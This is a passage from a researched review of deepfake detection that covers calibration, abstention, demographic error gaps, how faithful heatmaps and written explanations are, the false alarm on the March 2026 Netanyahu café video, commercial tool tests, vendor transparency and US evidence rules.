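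Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a set of videos that is half fake, and it gives a video a 0.9 probability of being fake, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 1 video in 1,000 is fake, the odds for that video fall to 9 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.9%. This assumes that the platform's real and fake videos otherwise resemble those in the calibration set.

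Lin and colleagues concluded that the thresholds of commercial tools also need expert calibration, because these tools often accepted political fakes as real.

### Declining to give a verdict

A detector can abstain when its score is inconclusive and leave the item to a person. Coverage is the share of items that receive a verdict. If a detector classifies 600 of 1,000 videos and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate on those videos is 2%. If it would have got 100 of the remaining 400 wrong, classifying everything would have raised the error rate to 11.2%. The drawback of abstaining is that someone has to examine those 400 videos.

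Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, propose a one-sided version. Their system either certifies an image as authentic or declines to judge, and never calls an image fake. The reasoning is that if an AI generator can closely reproduce a picture, nobody can establish from the picture alone that it is real. The system works as follows:

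1. It uses an AI image generator to find an input that should reproduce the picture, then generates a copy.
2. It compares the copy with the original using four measures of similarity and combines them into an "authenticity index", which is high when the generator reproduces the picture poorly.
3. It certifies the picture if the index exceeds a threshold that only 1% of AI-generated images exceed.

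A false positive here is a generated image certified as real, the reverse of the usual meaning for a detector.

Hashmi and colleagues tried the system on about 3,000 images from Reddit, which they treated as real. With thresholds for four recent generators, it certified between 55 and 79 of them (roughly 2% to 3%). With the threshold for Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, it certified 1,116. They take the difference as evidence that newer generators reproduce real pictures better. But the comparison is weak because they made all the copies with one newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, and changed only the threshold.

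Low coverage also makes the certificate less reliable than a 1% error rate suggests. If the system certifies 2% of real images and 1% of generated ones, a certificate only doubles the odds that an image is real. In a collection that is half real, about a third of the certified images would be generated. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of images.

The system may be harder to fool than ordinary detectors. Hashmi and colleagues attacked six detectors with small, tailored changes to 2,000 images, and the best detector's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 1.75%. To attack their own system, they generated 100 images from one prompt, chose the one with the highest index and altered it to raise the index further. The index rose from 0.0148 to 0.0154, still well below the threshold of 0.0365. A test on one prompt is not enough to show how well the system resists attack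 in general.

The system also needs access to a suitable generator, and a new threshold for each generator. Its main image tests used wholly generated pictures, so they don't show how it handles a face swap, where most of the picture is genuine. A small video test used 50 real and 50 fake clips from Deepfake-Eval-2024. The real clips tended to be harder to reproduce, but Hashmi and colleagues give no error rate for certifying them.

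### Errors by sex, skin tone and age

A threshold can also produce different error rates for different demographic groups. Trinh and Liu audited three detectors, some in more than one version, using real faces from two datasets with demographic labels. They made the fakes by blending pairs of faces from the same sex and racial group. The table shows the results for the detector with the highest overall AUC, an Xception network trained on blended faces.

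| Group | AUC | Real faces called fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 96.4% | 7.7% | 89.6% |
| All women | 95.9% | 14.0% | 91.9% |
| Caucasian men | 97.2% | 6.8% | 89.8% |
| African men | 93.8% | 9.4% | 84.6% |
| Asian women | 94.8% | 22.4% | 92.7% |

The AUCs for men and women differ by half a point, but the detector flags real women as fake almost twice as often as real men. It flags real Asian women more than three times as often as real Caucasian men.

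A detector can have equal AUCs for two groups but different error rates at the same threshold, because each AUC compares fakes only with real faces from the same group. Suppose three real faces in one group score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three fakes score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. In another group, every score is 0.15 higher. Both groups have an AUC of 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector makes no errors in the first group but flags a real face that scores 0.55 in the second.

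Overall error rates can also hide unequal false positive rates. Trinh and Liu report overall error rates of 9.8% for men and 9.9% for women, but false positive rates of 7.7% and 14.0%. The overall rates are nearly equal because the detector misses fewer fakes of women, which offset the extra false alarms in a test containing many fakes. On a platform where almost every face is real, the overall error rates would approach the false positive rates.

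Trinh and Liu suggest that the training data may be partly responsible. In FF++, 61.7% of the real videos show Caucasian people, and 59.4% of the fakes combine people of different sexes or racial groups. In the blended training images, Asian women's faces were pasted onto Caucasian women (35%) more often than onto other Asian women (21%). A detector could therefore learn the shortcut of associating Asian features with forgery. Trinh and Liu could not isolate the cause, and testing this explanation would require training the same detector on blends made only within groups.

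Later studies have looked at more attributes and tried to reduce the differences. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation that labelled five popular datasets for age, sex, skin colour and other features, and found imbalances in the data and biased performance in three detectors. *FairForensics* (2026) uses eight groups based on sex, race and age, but it divides age only into under 30 and 30 or over, so it can't show whether a detector performs differently on 35-year-olds and 75-year-olds. Its labels also come from FairFace, an automatic classifier whose mistakes would put some people in the wrong group.

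*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a larger test, with more than a million images, ten existing detectors and six groups defined by sex and skin tone. Its method repeatedly finds the grouping on which the detector does worst, then trains the detector to use features that work consistently across those groups. It also balances the groups in training and penalises differences in their false positive rates. The detector has an AUC above 99%, a false positive rate below 2.5% and the smallest gap in equalised odds, a standard that requires both true and false positive rates to match across groups. Its false positive rate and the gaps between groups are several times smaller than those of the strongest competing method.

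These results show that a detector can become fairer without losing accuracy, at least on one benchmark. A detector with an overall false positive rate of 2.5% could still have a much higher rate for one group, so a user would need the rate for each group. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that detectors often fail to generalise fairly to other datasets and kinds of manipulation. A difference between groups that disappears on one dataset may therefore return on another.

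The choice of fairness measure matters as well. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) uses three:

- the false positive disparity compares each group's false positive rate with the overall rate;
- the demographic parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of items that receive a given verdict;
- an adjusted AUC lowers the overall AUC when the AUCs of individual groups differ from it.

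Only the false positive disparity directly measures whether real people in one group are falsely accused more often. The parity gap can be large because the test set contains more fakes of one group. The adjusted AUC would show no problem in the example above, because both groups have an AUC of 100%.

Measuring the false positive rate for each group also requires real videos of many people in that group. Fewer than 5% of FF++'s real videos show people whom Trinh and Liu classed as African or Indian. If its test set of 140 real videos has the same proportions, it contains at most seven such videos, and one false alarm would raise the false positive rate on them by at least 14 points.

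## Interpretability and whether explanations are faithful

Someone whose genuine video a detector flags as fake will want to know why, and so will the editor or moderator who has to decide whether to believe the detector. Researchers use the word "interpretability" for three quite different ways of answering:

- Developers can build a detector around a cue that people understand, such as the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin.
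- A program can draw a heatmap over the image after the verdict, with the strongest colours on the regions that supposedly mattered most.
- A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can write an explanation, for example that two teeth are fused together.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what caused the detector's verdict. Suppose a detector flags a face swap because of its blending seam, but the accompanying text cites mismatched earrings. If the earrings don't match, the text is plausible and true of the image, but not faithful. A heatmap that highlights a blank wall looks absurd, but it is faithful if the detector used the wall.

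### The deletion test

Faithfulness can't be judged by looking at a heatmap, so researchers change the image and watch the score. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022) uses a deletion test, which works as follows:

1. Run the detector on a video and record its fake score.
2. Rank the pixels by the importance that the heatmap gives them.
3. Mask the most important pixels and run the detector again.
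4. Keep masking, in order of importance, and record the score each time.
5. Average the scores. A low average means that the score fell early, as it should if the heatmap found the pixels that mattered.

Suppose a fake scores 0.96, and its score falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 over four masking steps. The five scores average 0.34. If masking with another heatmap of the same fake gives 0.96, 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.05, the average is 0.64, so that heatmap is less faithful. According to the paper, even a faithful heatmap can look like noise and tell a person very little.

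### Detecting a pulse

Software can estimate a person's pulse from video because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. A detector that checked for a pulse would be easy to explain. DeepFakesON-Phys, which describes one such detector, reports an AUC of 99.9% on the face swaps in Celeb-DF v2.

In *PulseGuard*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) ran the released model on the talking-face fakes in Celeb-DF++ and measured an AUC of 57.6%. The AUC ranged from 38.4% for SadTalker to 71.6% for FLOAT, and was no better than chance for three of the seven generators. The researchers blame the detector's training, which used only face swaps, and its face-finding software, which handles turned heads poorly. They had to patch the old code but compared their result with the published figure for face swaps, so the patches may account for some of the difference.

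The fall is the opposite of what the pulse theory predicts. A pulse detector should catch talking faces more easily than face swaps, because a talking-face program starts from a still picture, which has no pulse, whereas some of the original person's pulse can survive underneath a swapped face. DeepFakesON-Phys may have learned to recognise something other than the pulse in face swaps.

Harraq and Aldwairi also built their own detector, PulseGuard. An existing program turns 160 video frames into a pulse-like curve, and a small network classifies the curve. On people who weren't in the training data, its AUC was 82.6%, ranging from 61.7% to 93.7% across generators. But they don't claim PulseGuard detects heartbeats. Other ways of extracting a signal worked about as well, so the curve may mostly reflect how rendering and compression change colours over time.

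They did rule out one likely shortcut, the difference in frame rate. The real videos run at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 24 or 25, so 160 frames cover 5.3 seconds of a real video but at least 6.4 seconds of a fake. When they converted all the videos to 30 frames per second, the AUC rose slightly, from 82.2% to 84.6%. The difference had therefore not inflated the original score, although the conversion could leave its own trace in the fakes.

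When a detector is designed around an understandable cue, such as a pulse, users know what the developers meant it to measure. Testing whether it actually measures the pulse would require removing the pulse from real videos, or adding one to fakes, and seeing whether the score changes.

### Grad-CAM and the background

Grad-CAM is a popular way of drawing heatmaps. The later layers of an image network produce feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the picture each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the fake score would change if each map became slightly stronger, then uses the results as weights:

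heat at a position = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the value of the first map at that position and w₁ is its weight. Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If their values at the mouth are 2 and 1, the heat there is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If their values in the background are 0.4 and 3, the sum is −0.4, which is set to zero. The heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. Heat on the mouth could come from badly drawn teeth or from a difference in compression.

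*TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used Grad-CAM to investigate the failures of TALL, the best of the seven detectors it tested on talking-head fakes. At a threshold that flags 1% of real videos, TALL caught 98% of the fakes from the generator EMOPortraits when it had been trained on fakes from that generator. It caught only 48% when both the generator and the people were new to it, although its AUC was still 97%.

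In the misclassified examples they show, the heatmaps mostly highlight the background. They conclude that TALL relies too much on background artefacts, probably because of a bias in its training data. In one fake that TALL detected, the heatmap highlights the neck, where EMOPortraits often leaves flaws, and they take this as a sign that TALL generalises.

These interpretations are based on example images, and the researchers didn't test them by removing or replacing the background. Heat outside the face also appeared on EMOPortraits fakes when TALL was detecting nearly all of them, so it doesn't always accompany failure. The background can also contain legitimate evidence of a fake, since these generators draw the whole frame and often warp what is behind the head.

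A shortcut is still plausible because the real and fake videos aren't paired. The fakes start from portraits in a photo collection, while the real videos come from FF++ and a collection of celebrity clips. Putting the same backgrounds behind real and fake faces would show how much TALL depends on the background.

A heatmap that highlights the face can be falsely reassuring. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) treats heat around the eyes, nose, mouth and facial boundaries as a sign that the detector uses meaningful evidence, but those areas make up much of any face crop. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that for 82% of correctly classified fakes, either a Grad-CAM map or a second kind of map overlapped meaningfully with the altered region. In a face swap, that region is most of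 the face, so a map could overlap with it by chance, and counting overlap from either map makes a chance match more likely.

*Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) presents heatmaps for six detectors on four images, only as illustrations. The heat is concentrated for the convolutional networks and more spread out for the others. But the heatmaps for two of the six detectors were made with a different method, which may explain part of the contrast.

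### Measuring the faithfulness of heatmaps

Deletion tests share a weakness with other tests that remove a cue, because the detector may classify a face with a blank or blurred patch as fake simply because it is unlike its training images. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, cite an earlier study in which such masking sometimes made a detector catch more fakes.

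They therefore added faint noise instead. They divided each fake into about 50 segments, picked the three that a heatmap ranked highest, and adjusted the noise in those segments for up to 50 rounds to make the detector classify the image as real. If the heatmap had found the regions that mattered to the detector, accuracy should fall sharply. The table shows the remaining accuracy of a detector trained on FF++, measured on 1,270 images of each kind of fake.

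| Heatmap method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |

LIME hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. It did best on three of the four kinds of fake. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was among the weaker methods. LIME had an advantage because it used the same kind of segments as the test, whereas the researchers had to average the other methods' heatmaps over them. The comparison also lacks a baseline of randomly chosen segments, which would show how much of the fall any noise would cause.

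The ranking of heatmap methods also depends on the test, so a claim that one method is the most faithful is incomplete without the name of the test. Tsigos and colleagues repeated the comparison on fewer images with the earlier study's method, which uses a heatmap of the real original to decide where to alter the matching fake. In that test, SOBOL did best on three of the four kinds of fake, and LIME went from best to worst on DeepFakes fakes.

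When a detector is very confident, changes in its score can understate how much a region matters. Masking an important region of a fake might lower the score only from 0.9999 to 0.999, even though the odds of "fake" fall from 9,999 to 1 to 999 to 1. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, avoided this problem by using a measure based on the ranking of regions. Across generators, the faithfulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps rose with the detector's AUC, with a correlation of 0.94. The analysis covers two convolutional detectors, but if the pattern holds for others, heatmaps are least dependable on fakes from unfamiliar generators, where a user would most want to check the verdict.

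A different approach is to look for a small edit that changes the verdict. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) uses an image generator to edit a fake until a particular detector classifies it as real, and favours edits confined to the pixels that matter most to that detector. The explanation is tied to the detector's behaviour, because an edit counts only if it changes the verdict. But it shows only one change that would be enough, and the detector may be responding to traces left by the image generator instead of the visible repair.

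### TriDF and written explanations

A written explanation can describe what is wrong with a face, which a heatmap can't. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang et al., 2025) tests how well language models do this. The benchmark has about 5,000 pairs of real and fake items and covers 16 types of deepfake in images, video and audio. Some alter a recording, using techniques such as face swapping, lip-syncing, reenactment and voice conversion. Others are fully synthetic, including talking heads, generated people and cloned voices.

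Human annotators recorded the visible or audible flaws in each fake. The benchmark then measures three things:

- Perception is the ability to recognise those flaws, for example in true-or-false questions or when the model already knows that the item is fake.
- Detection is accuracy at telling real from fake.
- Hallucination is the tendency to report flaws that the annotators did not record.

Two formulas apply to the written answers:

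Cover = recorded flaws that the answer mentions ÷ all recorded flaws

CHAIR = 1 − (recorded flaws that the answer mentions ÷ all flaws that the answer mentions)

If annotators recorded four flaws and an answer lists five, of which two are correct, Cover is 2/4 = 50% and CHAIR is 1 − 2/5 = 60%. The table gives image results for five of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Cover when told the image is fake | Accuracy, real or fake | CHAIR when it must decide for itself |
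|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 73.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 49.9% | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 62.4% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 51.5% | 53.7% | 87.4% |

When told that an image was fake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more flaws than any other model in the table, but three of those models were better at deciding whether an image was fake. According to the paper's summary, accurate perception is essential for reliable detection, but the later discussion describes the link as only moderate, which fits the table better.

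Jiang-Lin and colleagues also conclude that hallucination can severely disrupt detection. In the table, models that hallucinate more tend to be less accurate, but the scoring rules partly create this pattern, because a model that calls a fake "real" automatically gets the worst possible hallucination score (CHAIR). The instructions also told models to state the verdict before listing the flaws, so an invented flaw can't have caused the verdict unless the model had worked through the flaws before answering.

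Cover and CHAIR compare an answer with what people saw in the item. They can expose a false explanation, but they can't establish whether a true one influenced the verdict. The same limit applies to the evidence in *Not Every Cue Is Evidence* (2026), which trains a model to explain face forgeries. In one example, the model accepted a fake as real before training. After training, it called the image fake and pointed to three faulty boundaries, two of which matched flaws that annotators had marked. The match shows that the model described the face better, but it doesn't establish that those boundaries led it to change its verdict.

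### The 2026 explainable-detection challenge

The call for ACM Multimedia's *Deepfake Explainability Challenge* (2026) asked participants for "the explanation behind the model's decision", which means a faithful explanation, but the scoring measures something else. Under the rules described in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), a system labels each of 200,000 test images with a verdict, a detailed explanation for experts and a simple one for everyone else. The images show edited scenes and objects as well as people.

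The final score is calculated from these parts:

- detection = F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, averaged over the real and fake classes
- text = average of the detailed and simple scores, where the detailed score is similarity to a reference text and the simple score is 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × readability
- grounding = average agreement with the reference text on which things in the image matter and what is wrong with them, as judged by a language model
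- explanation = 0.4 × text + 0.6 × grounding
- final score = (detection + explanation) ÷ 2

The winning team, Pixel Sleuth, scored 0.942 for detection, 0.739 for text and 0.474 for grounding. Its explanation score was 0.4 × 0.739 + 0.6 × 0.474 = 0.580, and its final score was 0.761.

Every part of the explanation score except readability measures agreement with a reference text. According to *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the reference for each fake, describing its flaws based on the image, the real original, the editing instruction and a list of visible differences. The reference therefore describes the edit and contains no information about any competitor's detector.

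In the winning system, described in *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a DINOv3 classifier determines whether an image is fake. A separate language model then takes the image and the verdict and generates a justification. The language model receives no information about how the classifier reached its verdict, so it would generate the same text even if the classifier had used a shortcut.

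Their training method does make the text more accurate. They found that an untrained language model left out key evidence for 68.3% of sampled images and added irrelevant details for 57.7%. They trained it to prefer complete reference texts over versions with evidence removed or irrelevant details inserted. On their own test images, agreement with the references about the evidence rose from 0.42 after ordinary training to 0.52 with their method. They call the result faithful, but the improvement was in agreement with the references.

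Other entries also separated detection from explanation. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026) trained one of its detectors on 2.97 million images from several datasets, but its explanation models on only the 450,000 training images from XPlainVerse. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026), which describes the third-placed entry, also generated explanations from a given verdict. But it used the reference explanations to mark suspicious regions when training the detector, which might bring the detector's evidence closer to what the text describes.

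The fifth-placed team, HIT VIRLAB, passed the detector's internal features to the language model, so the model could at least draw on the detector's evidence when writing its explanation. The team had the lowest grounding scores of the five finalists, but its design differed in other ways too, so passing on the features may not have caused the low scores. The rules gave no credit for connecting the explanation to the detector in this way.

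The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. When five people independently explained the same ten fakes, their agreement was 0.50 on the things that mattered and 0.44 on the evidence. Pixel Sleuth's agreement with the references was 0.53 and 0.42, respectively. Ten images are too few for a firm comparison, but about 0.5 may be as high as two reasonable explanations of the same image usually score.

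Similarity to the wording of reference explanations is an especially poor guide. Narang and colleagues trained a language model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, to detect and explain fakes, then tested it on new generators. Its detection score fell from 96.2% to 25.1%, and its agreement with the reference explanations about the evidence fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Its similarity score, measured with BERTScore, fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. IJCAI AI Safety Workshop's *Track 3 Overview* (2026) lists BERTScore as its metric for explanations.

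ACM Multimedia's *TRIDENT* (2026), another challenge, uses TriDF's three measures and checks whether an explanation fabricates evidence. This is stricter than comparing wording, but it still tests the explanation against the item, not against what caused the verdict. To test faithfulness, the organisers could repair the flaw an explanation mentions and see whether the fake score falls. They could also give the language model the wrong verdict and see whether it writes an equally confident justification.

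### Whether an explained verdict deserves more trust

The usual argument is that an explanation gives users reasons they can check, so a verdict with good reasons is more likely to be right. This works only if wrong verdicts tend to come with worse explanations. In terms of odds:

odds that the verdict is right, given a convincing explanation = earlier odds × (share of right verdicts with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong verdicts with one)

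Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones come with convincing explanations, a convincing explanation raises the odds that a verdict is right to 12 to 1, or 92%. If a fluent language model can convincingly justify 85% of the wrong verdicts, the explanation adds almost nothing, because the odds rise only to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%.

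An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If it mentions fused teeth and an editor zooms in and sees them, the editor has evidence about the image, even if the detector relied on something else. Faithfulness matters when deciding whether to rely on the detector itself, for instance on an image with no visible flaw. Checking by eye also has limits. In the XPlainVerse study, people labelled the selected fakes "real" 44.9% of the time and "manipulated" 46.1% of the time. Many of the flaws were therefore not obvious.

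The user research that Narang and colleagues report mostly measures preferences. Annotators preferred the detailed model-written explanations to human-written ones by 61.8% to 30.0%. Most favoured the detailed style for technical users, while the simple style had a small lead for the general public. The researchers also cite a study of a tool called LayLens, where simpler explanations reduced mental effort and made users more confident. Greater confidence is helpful only if the detector is right, and harmful otherwise. In the challenge paper, the researchers leave to future work the question of whether explanations help people verify and act on verdicts.

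To answer that, a study would have to show people both right and wrong verdicts, with and without explanations, and measure how often they accept each kind. Suppose a detector is right on 80 of 100 videos. Without explanations, users accept 60 of the 80 right verdicts and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right verdicts and 16 of the wrong ones. The users' accuracy rises from 72% to 76%, even though they accept twice as many of the detector's mistakes.

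## Transparency and trustworthiness in use

Trust is a user's willingness to act on a detector's verdict, while trustworthiness is what would justify that willingness. Someone who accepts a detector's mistakes because its explanations sound convincing trusts it too much. People can also trust a detector too little, for example if one famous mistake leads them to ignore a tool that is usually right.

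### One detector, four decisions

A detector can be trustworthy for one job and not for another. The table shows what four users would need from a detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of real items.

| Use | What follows a "fake" verdict | What the user most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening uploads to a platform | The platform removes, labels or reviews the post | Very few false alarms, at similar rates for all groups |
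| Checking a clip in a newsroom | A journalist investigates before publishing | Known error rates on compressed clips that already look suspicious |
| Verifying a customer's identity remotely | The customer has to pass another check | Resistance to people who prepare a fake to pass and try repeatedly |
| Giving evidence in court | A judge or jury weighs the verdict, and the other side challenges it | A method that both sides can examine and repeat |

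A 5% false positive rate is too high for a platform to remove posts automatically. Fakes are rare among uploads, so nearly all the removed posts would be genuine. The detector might still be good enough for deciding which posts human moderators look at first.

A newsroom checks fewer clips, and a larger share of them is likely to be fake. A journalist can ask who filmed a clip and look for other recordings, so a false alarm may waste only an hour. But the 90% and 5% figures are useful to the journalist only if they hold for clips from social media, and good results on academic datasets don't guarantee that.

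A bank that checks customers' faces by video can refer the 5% of honest applicants the detector wrongly flags to a member of staff. Repeated attempts by a fraudster are a harder problem. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A limit of three attempts reduces this to 27%. A fraudster who learns from each failure would have a higher chance in both cases.

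In court, the other side has to be able to challenge a detector's result, so it needs to know how the detector performed in tests and be able to run the file through it again. This can conflict with the needs of a bank, which wants frequent, unannounced updates because they make the detector harder to fool. If the vendor no longer has last year's version, an expert witness can't reproduce last year's result.

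### The Netanyahu video

In March 2026, false rumours spread that an Iranian missile strike had killed or maimed Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. On 15 March he posted a video of himself at a café to show otherwise. Many viewers already expected a fake, partly because of answers from Grok, the chatbot built into X. They pointed to coffee that stayed still in the cup and a pocket that seemed to warp. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, explains that these viewers had mistaken ordinary effects of heavy video compression for signs of AI.

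Users then shared the clip with a result from Hive, a commercial detector that rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, describe how people hostile to Israel cited this number as proof that Netanyahu was dead. The three work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources.

The video was authentic. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, matched its beams and shelves to those in a September 2025 video of the same café, and the café posted its own pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a detection company, analysed the picture and sound and found no sign of AI. BOOM published findings from three teams of experts, who also found no significant evidence of manipulation. Their detectors classified the facial movements and gaze as natural.

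Nobody outside Hive knows why the tool failed, and Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions. Blachez and colleagues suspect a filter or light edit that blurred the background. BOOM's experts think the blur came from portrait mode, a phone setting that keeps a person sharp and artificially blurs the background. Either would be a harmless edit that treats two regions of the picture differently, like the retouched portraits that GenD scores as fake. Filming the same scene with and without portrait mode and comparing Hive's scores would test the portrait-mode explanation.

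One false alarm is also too little evidence to estimate how often Hive raises them. On the political videos that Lin and colleagues collected, most of its errors were fakes that it accepted as real. Neither the people who shared the 96.9% figure nor those who doubted it had any way of knowing whether the tool was reliable on a compressed phone video with a blurred background.

### Five tools and 45 images

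Blachez and colleagues followed up the incident by testing five commercial tools on 15 authentic photographs of the 2026 Iran war. They also used AI to make two altered versions of each photograph, one with improved lighting and a blurred background, and one with a changed meaning, for instance through an added missile strike. They counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated". The images are news photographs and satellite pictures rather than faces, but people use tools of this kind to check faces too.

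| Tool | Real photos flagged | Lightly edited photos flagged | Heavily altered photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |

Hive's last result is uncertain because NewsGuard reports it both as nine of the 15 images (60%) and as 73.33%, which would be 11 images.

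Hive and Sightengine seem more cautious about flagging images than the other tools. They flagged no real photographs but accepted many that AI had heavily altered. Caution can't explain all the differences between the tools, because ScamAI flagged more real photographs than AI or Not and still caught fewer of the heavily altered ones. With only 15 images of each kind, some of these differences may be chance. A tool that raises no false alarms on 15 photographs could still have a false positive rate as high as 18%.

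The middle column depends largely on what the companies mean by "AI-generated". Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, told NewsGuard that its model classifies a real image as manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its basic model looks for images that are fully generated or heavily edited. ScamAI's model can therefore classify a real photograph brightened with an AI filter as manipulated, which is correct by the company's definition but can mislead a reader who wants to know whether the event happened.

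### How false alarms help people dismiss genuine footage

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. A detector that wrongly flags a real recording adds to it, because the person can then cite a score from an apparently neutral source.

Even a poor detector's false alarm can help someone dismiss a genuine photograph, because they can try several tools and publish only the verdict that suits them. In NewsGuard's test, five tools raised ten false alarms on 15 real photographs. These fell on between 6 and 10 of the photographs, depending on how much the tools' mistakes overlapped, so a person who tried all five could have found a "fake" verdict for 40% to 67% of them. Someone who wants a fake to pass as real can use the same method.

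Corrections take longer to produce than screenshots, and BOOM concludes that people online had already made up their minds about the café video by the time the expert teams had examined it.

### What a user needs to know

Transparency means disclosing information about a detector, such as its training data, tests, error rates and known limits. A detector can be transparent without being interpretable, and vice versa. A classifier that calls a video fake because the file is large is interpretable, but if its maker doesn't disclose the cut-off or the test results, nobody can tell how often it is wrong. No one can tell from GenD's parameters how it reaches a verdict, but its developers published what they trained it on, its score on each test set and how many videos they dropped because the software found no face.

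WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has published a benchmark called TRIED for judging detection tools. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), WITNESS (2025) asks that each tool's purpose, capabilities and limitations be explained in terms that non-technical users understand, and that testers use the compressed, edited and noisy files found on messaging apps. The benchmark also covers accessibility and fairness. These requests come from WITNESS's experience with detection tools. Its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that in 36% of the cases its rapid-response force analysed, the tools gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor file quality or unrepresentative training data. Tech Policy Press describes a case from Sudan in which the tools could not assess a leaked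 walkie-talkie recording because their developers had never trained them on that kind of sound.

Taken together with NIST's plans and a draft US evidence rule, both described below, these demands suggest that someone relying on a face detector needs to know:

- what the vendor counts as fake, and whether that includes a beauty filter or a blurred background;
- which people, cameras and kinds of fake the training data covered;
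- the true and false positive rates at the recommended threshold, for degraded files and for each demographic group, with the number of items tested;
- how often the tool gives no verdict, for example because it finds no face;
- which version produced the verdict, and whether anyone repeated the tests after the last update;
- who ran the tests, and whether outsiders can repeat them.

Vendors' advertising falls well short of this. AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy on a public academic dataset, and ScamAI advertises 95.3%. ZeroGPT gives no accuracy figure for its image detector. Accuracy alone does not determine the false positive rate. If 90% of a test set is fake, a tool that catches every fake can be 98.9% accurate while wrongly flagging 11% of the real images.

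### The case for vendor secrecy

Buyers often can't compare commercial detectors, even when someone has tested them. Chandra and colleagues ran commercial tools on Deepfake-Eval-2024, but their contracts with the companies prevented them from naming the tools. The study shows that good image detectors were on sale, but a newsroom can't use it to choose one.

Companies have some reasons to want their test results kept anonymous. Details of a detector can help people evade it. A poor result on a small or unusual test could also hurt a company's reputation for years, although its product changes every few months. And a company that expects bad publicity may refuse to take part if it will be named, so researchers may only be able to get anonymous results.

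Disclosure raises concerns about evasion mainly when it covers a detector's parameters and training examples. Keeping these secret gives only limited protection, because attacks tailored to one detector often fool others. An attacker learns very little from an overall error rate. A breakdown by type of fake would be more useful to them, for example if it showed that a tool misses avatars, but anyone with an account can find that out by uploading a few. Publishing the version, date and sample size addresses the reasonable fear of an unfair test better than hiding the tool's name.

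The risk that companies will refuse access is more serious for products sold only under contract, because researchers can often test publicly available tools without the company's help. NewsGuard tested the free or cheapest version of five tools, named them all, and printed the replies of the four companies that responded. For products sold only under contract, an independent laboratory could examine each detector under a confidentiality agreement and publish its error rates alongside its name. This would let buyers compare detectors while protecting their designs.

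### US evidence rules

US federal courts have no evidence rule written for deepfake detectors. Rule 702 sets the reliability standard for expert witnesses, so it applies when a forensic expert relies on a detector, but it doesn't clearly apply when the witness only uploaded the file and printed the answer. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, sets out a draft Rule 707 that would cover the second case in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

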